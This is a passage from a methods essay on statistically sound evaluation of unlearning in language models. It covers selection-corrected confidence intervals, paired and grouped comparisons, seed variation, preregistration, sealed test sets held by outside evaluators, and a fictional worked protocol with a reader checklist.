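These intervals become extremely wide when the runner-up is close. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, which starts with a simultaneous interval that is almost certain to contain the true value and then makes the conditional calculation within it. The table applies both methods to the 28 percent winner, assuming independent errors. The hybrid corrects for 200 candidates and uses 0.5 percentage points of the 5 percent error allowance on the simultaneous interval.

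| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Upper limit, conditional | Upper limit, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 28.0% | 31.5% | 31.6% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| 28.5% | 32.1% | 52.0% | 35.6% |

If the runner-up scored 36 percent, the winner meets the 32 percent limit, and correcting for the search barely changes its result. If the runner-up was only about three questions behind, the conditional interval is nearly useless, and even the corrected estimate is above the limit. The number of candidates affects the conditional interval only through the runner-up's score. A long search usually produces a close runner-up, so the hybrid interval is safer in that case.

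The hybrid has a weaker guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that it is right 95 percent of the time on average over all the candidates that might have won, but not necessarily for each possible winner. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, get shorter conditional intervals by adding some randomness to the choice of winner, and suggest using their method for top-ranked models on leaderboards. A team would have to add the randomness when choosing, so the method doesn't work for a winner already chosen without it.

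These corrections can substantially change a conclusion. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on matching donations to charity, and their corrected estimates for the best treatment were below the ordinary interval's lower end.

These corrections are meant for reporting a result, and a team should still choose its configuration by the uncorrected scores. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared corrections for randomized experiments and found that choosing by the uncorrected averages consistently gave results closest to those of the best possible choice.

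### When the search was adaptive and unrecorded

A fresh sample gives a valid interval for the selected result after any search, even one that nobody recorded. Simultaneous intervals also remain valid when the selection rule was informal or has been forgotten, but only if the team fixed the list of possible configurations before seeing any scores. If a team tried 40 configurations from a fixed grid of 200, choosing each based on the previous score, it should correct for all 200, because different scores could have led it to try a different 40.

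If the team invented new loss functions or filters while tuning, there was no fixed list of candidates to correct for. A bound is then possible only if the team limited and recorded what it learned from the test, as in schemes for reusing a held-out set.

Conditional and hybrid intervals both need a known selection rule. Neufeld and colleagues warn that the full conditional method is unlikely to suit a choice made through unrecorded exploration. If a paper describes only its final configuration, readers can't use either kind of interval, so they need a result on fresh questions.

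### Comparing two methods on the same questions

When two methods answer the same questions, an evaluator should compare them question by question. Separate intervals for each method do not account for some questions being easy for both.

Suppose method A gets 178 of 637 sealed questions right and method B gets 210, a difference of 5.0 points. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a half-width of 5.1 points, so the evaluator couldn't tell which method removes more. But suppose the answers show that only A was right on 34 questions and only B was right on 66. If these numbers are $a$ and $b$, and there are $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

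$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}},$$

or 1.6 points here. The interval then runs from 2.0 to 8.1 points, so A removes more. Pairing doesn't correct for selection, so if the team tuned either method on these questions, the difference still includes that method's selection gap.

### Resampling by fact or entity

The intervals so far ignore links between questions. An evaluator can allow for them by resampling whole groups:

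1. Group the questions by fact or person, as for a grouped split.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score from all the questions in the drawn groups. When comparing two methods, use the same groups for both and calculate the difference.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval.

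Suppose the 637 questions cover about 160 facts, with four questions each, and results for questions about the same fact have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error then rises from 1.8 to about 2.5 points, and the confidence interval's half-width rises from 3.5 to 4.9. A fresh score of 28 percent would have an upper limit of 32.9 and would no longer pass.

With few groups, resampling is unreliable and tends to give intervals that are too narrow. TOFU's smallest forget set has only two authors, so resampling by author can produce only three different scores, however many times the evaluator repeats it.

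Intervals based on a normal approximation are also unreliable for scores near zero. Lanyon and colleagues suggest Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 100 percent. If a model answers 2 of 40 open-ended questions correctly, the normal-approximation interval is −1.8 to 11.8 percent, while the Wilson interval is 1.4 to 16.5 percent. The first interval includes impossible negative values, and its upper limit is too low, which makes the model look safer than the evidence supports.

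### Including variation between seeds

An interval based on questions alone covers one unlearned model, not new runs of the method with other seeds.

Suppose seeds move the true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as in an earlier example. For one run, the half-width for the method's average accuracy is

$$1.96\sqrt{1.8^2+1.3^2}\approx 4.4 \text{ points}.$$

Averaging ten runs with different seeds reduces the margin of error to 3.6 points if the errors due to the questions are the same in every run. More runs can't bring it below 3.5 points, because they all use the same questions. The team also can't estimate the standard deviation between seeds, 1.3 points, from a single run. With three runs, the multiplier for the seed part of the margin should be 4.3 instead of 1.96, because three results give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation.

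The evaluator should run both methods on the same set of trained models and compare the results seed by seed. Otherwise, one method might score better because its models happened to be easier to unlearn from.

### Four methods compared in RULER

*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) tests whether unlearning leaves internal traces that ordinary tests miss. Cosma and Finke trained small neural networks on ten datasets of tabular records, with ten training seeds each, and applied four unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning on the retain data, and SCRUB.

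Two proposed measures use the activations just before the output layer. $M_2$ tests whether the forget records are as close to their positions in a retrained model as the retain records are. $M_4$ needs no retrained model and tests whether forget records are unusually close to their nearest retain records.

Comparing four methods in pairs on four metrics takes 24 tests, because four methods make six pairs. If the methods did not differ and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 71 percent. Cosma and Finke used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant.

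After correction, no pair differed significantly on $M_2$, $M_4$ or a membership attack. Fine-tuning and SCRUB each had higher retain accuracy than gradient ascent and NegGrad+, but these differences were barely significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.046 in all four comparisons.

A table ranking these methods by $M_2$ would therefore suggest differences that the data don't support. But Cosma and Finke go further than the tests justify when they call the methods interchangeable on the representation metrics. Finding no significant difference is not evidence that two methods are equal, particularly with only ten datasets. To show that they are, the interval for the difference would have to lie within a margin fixed in advance.

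The study also shows how much a test's result can depend on whether it accounts for the grouping of runs by dataset. For gradient ascent with 5 percent of the data forgotten, a test that treats all 100 runs as independent detects a trace on $M_2$ (p < 0.001). A model that allows for similarity between runs on the same dataset gives p = 0.064, and a test on the ten dataset averages gives p = 0.131. On $M_4$, runs on the same dataset have a correlation of 0.89, so the 100 runs provide only about as much information as 11 independent runs.

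The correction for 24 tests doesn't cover choices within a metric. $M_2$ compares the forget records with the median retain record. Cosma and Finke report that using the mean instead reduces the number of significant traces from 12 of 12 to 3 of 12 in the test that treats runs as independent, and reverses the sign in five cases. Fixing the main metric in advance therefore has to include details such as the choice between median and mean.

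### Claiming that removal and retention both passed

An unlearning claim usually has two parts, for example that forget accuracy is below 32 percent and MMLU accuracy is above 55 percent. Suppose a frozen model scores 28 percent on 637 sealed forget questions and 56.5 percent on 7,000 sealed MMLU questions. The intervals are 24.5 to 31.5 percent for forget accuracy and 55.3 to 57.7 percent for MMLU accuracy. The first is entirely below 32 percent and the second is entirely above 55 percent, so the joint claim passes.

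The team doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the model must pass both. If the model's true forget accuracy is 32 percent or more, it can pass only when the removal interval is too low, which happens at most 2.5 percent of the time, whatever the retention score. The same limit applies if the model's true retention is inadequate. The team does need a correction if it would claim success after passing just one test, or if it wants 95 percent confidence that both intervals contain the true values. For 95 percent confidence in both intervals, a multiplier of 2.24 instead of 1.96 is enough.

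Good models fail more often when a joint claim requires them to pass both tests. If a model has an 80 percent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes both only 64 percent of the time. When a good model fails, it is usually on the shorter test. With 400 MMLU questions, the same 56.5 percent would have a lower limit of 51.6, and the claim would fail on retention for the same model.

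The team should still correct for selection. If it searches 200 configurations for one that passes both tests, it should use the multiplier for 200 candidates on each score. It doesn't need the multiplier for 400, because a bad configuration is accepted only if it passes a test it should fail. In the running example, the removal limit would again be 34.6 percent, so the joint claim would fail even if retention were perfect.

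## A complete protocol worked through

In this fictional example, a developer wants to publish the weights of an 8-billion-parameter language model, but only after removing its knowledge of one hazardous subject. An outside evaluator has written 1,300 four-option questions on the subject, two for each of 650 facts, and the original model answers 64 percent of them correctly. The reference is a similar model whose developers filtered the subject out of its training data, and it answers 26 percent correctly. The developer wants to compare a new unlearning method with gradient difference, NPO and RMU, trying 50 configurations of each.

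### Writing the claim and the pass limits

Before the first unlearning run, the team writes down what it hopes to claim. The published model should no longer know the subject, should keep its general ability, and should not easily relearn the subject. The team sets a limit for each part of the claim.

| Measurement on sealed questions | Original model | The whole 95 percent interval must be |
|---|---|---|
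| Four-option accuracy | 64% | Below 33% |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 52% | Below 15% |
| MMLU accuracy | 58% | Above 55% |
| Four-option accuracy after brief retraining | Not applicable | Below 40% |

The team sets these limits before seeing what the methods can achieve, based on the reference model's scores and how much leftover knowledge its risk reviewers will accept. Otherwise, it would be tempted to choose limits the methods could meet.

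A separate claim is that the new method removes more than the best older one. This claim passes if the interval for the question-by-question difference between the two methods is entirely above zero. The developer can publish the model even if this claim fails. Both claims concern particular trained models, so the team needs only one run of each method.

### Choosing the size of the sealed part

The evaluator keeps both questions about a fact together when splitting the set, and the team has to decide how many to seal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models. If each model always gives the same answer to the same question, it is

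$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the question-by-question difference in scores. For right-or-wrong answers, this is roughly the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. With a 5 percent false-positive rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values add up to 2.80. In Miller's example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions.

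The team estimates $\omega^2$ from a pilot on 200 questions that will go into the selection part. Pairs of unlearned models disagree on about 16 percent of these questions. Results for two questions about the same fact have a correlation of 0.3, so the team divides the number of questions by 1.3.

| Sealed | Selection | Smallest lead detected 80% of the time | Highest true accuracy that passes 80% of the time | Standard error during the search |
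|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 900 | 6.4 points | 25.9% | 1.7 points |
| 650 | 650 | 5.0 | 27.3% | 2.0 |
| 800 | 500 | 4.5 | 27.9% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 4.0 | 28.4% | 3.0 |

The team seals 800 questions. If it sealed only 400, a model would have to score almost at chance to pass reliably, and if it sealed 1,000, the search would be so noisy that it would often pick a worse configuration.

The pilot should include some aggressive configurations. Two models that guess independently at 27 percent accuracy disagree on 39 percent of questions, which would raise the smallest detectable lead from 4.5 to 7.1 points. Sampling answers adds more noise, but asking each question several times reduces it. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

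A test that is too small to detect an effect reliably can also mislead when it does detect one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that significant differences in small samples tend to exaggerate the true difference. If the new method's true lead were 3 points, a test with the 800 questions would detect it less than half the time, and the detected leads would average about 4.4 points.

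The evaluator then writes one fill-in-the-blank question for each of the 400 sealed facts, seals half of MMLU, and removes from the forget data any passages that answer sealed questions. The team receives the 500 selection questions and the other half of MMLU.

### Fixing the search rules

Each method gets 50 random draws from its own range of settings. At half an hour per run, the search takes 100 hours on one GPU. The team writes the selection rule into the plan:

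1. Reject any configuration that scores below 56.5 percent on the selection half of MMLU. This floor is above the 55 percent limit to allow for noise.
2. Compress each remaining model and reject it if its forget accuracy rises by more than 3 points.
3. For each method, keep the configuration with the lowest four-option accuracy, counting anything below 25 percent as 25. Break ties by MMLU accuracy.
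4. Compare the new method only with the older method that has the lowest selection score.

Compression is now part of the tuning, so the team reserves retraining as its unused recovery test.

The scoring code needs checking before the search begins. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes an automated search over the prompts and settings around a small language model. The search found an improvement that held up on new questions, but the program that sent the questions had been including the correct answer with each one. New questions couldn't expose the leak because the same program sent them, and sealed questions would miss it for the same reason. The team therefore reads some raw prompts and scores the original model, the reference model and a program that always answers A, which should get about 25 percent.

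### Logging every scored run

Only one script can open the question files, and it logs every run, including crashed and debugging runs. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate computer screens, lists what to record for each evaluation on its private questions: the versions of the data, code and prompts, the model, the time, the number of retries and the reason for any failure. The team also records the random seed, the answer to every question, the reason for the run and any change it made afterwards.

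A typical entry might record that run 87 used NPO with seed 3, scored 38.2 percent, and led to no change because the grid was fixed. If a run led to a new loss term, its entry would show that the search had become adaptive.

By the end of the search, the log has 226 entries: 200 for the planned configurations, 12 for the pilot and 14 for repeats after crashes. The new method's best configuration scores 26.4 percent on the selection questions. NPO, the best older method, scores 34.0 percent, so the new method appears to lead by 7.6 points.

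Using the saved answers, the team runs the split-half experiment before opening the sealed questions. It finds a selection gap of about 3 points for the new method, whose best configurations are nearly equal, and less than 1 point for NPO, which has one clear winner. The new method's expected sealed score is therefore about 29.4 percent. A model passes the first limit only if it gets at most 235 of the 800 questions right, which is also 29.4 percent, so the team has about an even chance of passing. It could sensibly keep improving the method, because the sealed questions are still unused, but in this example it decides to go ahead with the sealed test.

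### Freezing the models and opening the sealed questions

The team publishes a timestamped file containing the plan, the log, and cryptographic hashes of both models' weights and the scoring code. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters that file. The evaluator then scores both frozen models, the original model and the reference model on all the sealed questions. The original model gets 64 percent on both the selection questions and the sealed questions, so neither set is clearly harder.

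If the model passes, the evaluator runs the unused recovery test on both it and the reference model, retraining a copy of each on the 250 facts in the selection part and scoring the copies on the 800 sealed questions. The table shows two possible outcomes, with intervals that account for paired questions.

| Measurement | Selection questions | Sealed: the gain survives | Sealed: the gain shrinks |
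|---|---|---|---|
| New method, four options | 26.4% | 27.8% (24.2 to 31.3) | 31.3% (27.6 to 34.9) |
| NPO, four options | 34.0% | 34.3% | 33.8% |
| Lead over NPO | 7.6 points | 6.5 (3.4 to 9.6) | 2.5 (−0.7 to 5.7) |
| New method, fill in the blank | Not scored | 9.0% (6.6 to 12.2) | 11.0% (8.3 to 14.4) |
| New method, MMLU | 57.0% | 56.8% (55.6 to 58.0) | 56.6% (55.4 to 57.8) |
| New method after retraining | Not run | 35.6% (31.8 to 39.4) | Not run |

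**If the gain survives**, the team can claim that this model met every limit set in advance and removed more knowledge of this subject than the best NPO model did. It should report 27.8 percent as its result and 26.4 percent only as a selection score. It can't claim that the knowledge is gone. Retraining raised the unlearned model's accuracy by about 8 points but the reference model's by only 2, so the unlearned model had probably kept some of the knowledge. Longer retraining might recover more. The result also doesn't show that the method would work with another seed, on another model or for another subject.

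**If the gain shrinks**, the team can still claim that accuracy fell from 64 to about 31 percent with little loss of general ability. But the interval reaches 34.9 percent, so the model fails. The team also can't claim that its method beats NPO, and it can't call the two methods equal because the true lead could be almost 6 points. The team reports the failure and saves the recovery test for a later attempt.

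The same model could produce either result. If its true accuracy were 29.4 percent, more than a third of sealed scores would be at least as far from that value as either of these. A pass therefore supports only the claim that the true accuracy lies within the interval, and a narrow failure doesn't prove that the method is bad.

### Trying again after a failure

The 800 sealed questions become selection questions as soon as the team uses their results to change the method. The team then has 1,300 questions for tuning but needs new sealed ones, and 800 more would cost about $38,000 at WMDP's cost per question. The second report should include the first failure, because readers need to know how many attempts the team made.

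A team that expects to need a second attempt can plan for one efficiently by arranging, before the first opening, for the evaluator to report only "pass" or "fail" for the first model. The team then halves each test's usual chance of wrongly passing a bad model. This lowers the four-option pass mark from 235 correct answers to 231 and tightens the other limits similarly. Splitting the sealed part into two sets of 400 would be much less efficient, as the planning table shows.

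### LOCUS

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) describes a procedure with a similar freeze. Its method, LOCUS, finds the parts of a model that matter most for hazardous answers. It removes the directions in those parts that separate hazardous questions from harmless ones, then fine-tunes a small share of the weights there.

The protocol splits each WMDP subject at random into four parts: 20 percent for finding the relevant parts of the model, 30 percent for estimating the directions, 30 percent for fine-tuning and 20 percent for testing. It compares configurations on the first three parts and on separate retention data. Among the configurations that achieve at least 90 percent of the largest drop in WMDP accuracy, it selects the one that retains the most general ability. If the largest drop were 25 points, any configuration with a drop of at least 22.5 points would qualify.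 It uses the test part only after selecting the configuration.

Besides sparing the model unnecessary damage, this rule biases the winner's forget score less than choosing the lowest score would, because the winner doesn't need the luckiest one. The rule does favour a lucky retention score, but Das and Roy report retention on separate benchmarks. They also run the recovery tests after the freeze, with no further tuning.

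On Qwen3-8B, average WMDP accuracy fell from 62.1 to 38.9 percent, still well above chance. Gradient ascent reached 39.8 percent, so the main reported advantage is retention, at 95.8 percent of the original model's general ability compared with 87.4 percent. A reader can't yet check several parts of this result:

- Das and Roy split WMDP by question, so closely related questions can fall on both sides. The method also trains on WMDP questions, which means that the test part measures removal only for the same format and the same writers.
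- They don't describe how they tuned the older methods, or which questions they used for their plots of accuracy under different settings. If they used the test part, they may have seen its scores before the freeze.
- They mention one fixed split in one place and a new split for each of three seeds in another. With new splits, most test questions for one seed would be construction questions for another.
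- Their error bars show only variation between runs. A single test part has about 255 biology questions, so the reported 37.8 percent would have a margin of about 6 points.

Some published numbers also don't fit the description. The original Qwen model's chemistry accuracy has a reported standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs. With about 82 test questions, one answer is worth 1.2 points, so the standard deviation must be at least 0.6 unless all three runs score the same. The five benchmark scores for gradient ascent on Qwen average about 79 percent of the original, but the reported figure is 87.4. That error would make LOCUS look worse than it should, but it shows why a freeze can't replace releasing the answers and code, which Das and Roy plan to do after acceptance.

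### Other frozen plans

Xu and Chen give a fuller example of preregistration, which means publishing an analysis plan before seeing the results. They froze the plans for four studies with timestamps and hashes, and split the questions 40/20/40 into parts for searching, replication and testing. For data about people, they kept each person's records in one part. They excluded test rows that earlier work had used, then checked whether including them changed the results. In the fourth study, they forgot to record some hashes before the first replication run, so they labelled all of that study's results as descriptive.

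*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reprints its four frozen plans in full, with dated amendments. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis before the model used to test it exists. An unlearning team could likewise freeze its settings and apply them to the next suitable open-weight model, which would directly test whether the method works on new models.

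Freezing a plan doesn't prevent bias when authors choose which results to report after testing. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for ways to make coding agents cheaper to run. They froze each candidate before held-out testing and rejected any that failed, without revising it. They used 11 of the 51 held-out tasks to accept candidates and reserved the other 40 for the final evaluation. But their main results average all 51 tasks, and one of the two versions they report is the single change that scored highest on those tasks. That version's 5.3 percent gain is therefore partly due to selection.

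### Who should hold the sealed questions

Authors can hold the questions themselves at no extra cost, as in *Revisiting the Past* and *LLM unbranding*, but readers then have to trust that nobody looked early. A published hash proves that the questions haven't changed since a certain date, but not that nobody read them. Authors could also register several sets and reveal only the most favourable. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a method designed to prevent both this and backdating. Several independent servers register a hidden data set, and a public source of randomness determines which items outsiders may inspect.

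Benchmark hosts can hide the test questions from every team and run all methods in the same way. This is harder for unlearning because a method needs the forget data. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran the teams' code themselves because a team with the private forget and retain data could have retrained the model on the retain data. Hosts can also introduce selection bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few companies test many private versions and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. A host should therefore publish how many versions each team submitted.

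An outside evaluator is the best choice to test a safety claim, because the developer has a strong interest in passing. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recommends test items that an independent party holds and never releases, but asks whether any organisation can afford to collect them. Open weights make evaluation easier because the evaluator can run the model on its own computers. For models with secret weights, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes secure hardware that hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

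Secrecy makes a result harder to reproduce. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a compromise in which a benchmark publishes half its questions, so that a gap between a model's scores on the two halves can reveal leakage. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for sealed tasks, frozen submissions and one standard scoring system, with everything released afterwards. Releasing questions about hazardous subjects would be unwise, but an evaluator can still publish the log, the scoring code and each model's right-or-wrong results under coded question numbers.

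In a methods paper, the authors can hold the questions themselves if they also release the log and the answers. But when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model that could cause serious harm, someone outside the developer should also be able to check the result.

### A checklist for readers

If a paper doesn't answer the first two questions, treat its removal score as a selection score.

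1. Which questions did the authors use to choose the configuration, and do any of them count towards the reported result?
2. How many configurations, checkpoints and seeds did they score for each method, including preliminary runs?
3. Does the unseen material match the claim, whether that concerns particular records, a whole subject, new requests or new models?
4. Did each older method get its own search, with as many trials as the new one?
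5. Is there a dated record of the frozen configuration, the pass limits and the main metric?
6. Who held the sealed questions, and how many times did anyone score a model on them?
7. Was the test large enough to detect the claimed difference, and do the intervals cover the choice of questions as well as the seeds?
8. Did the authors use a question format and a recovery test that played no part in tuning, and did they run a reference model through both?
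9. Are the published averages and error bars possible, given the number of questions?
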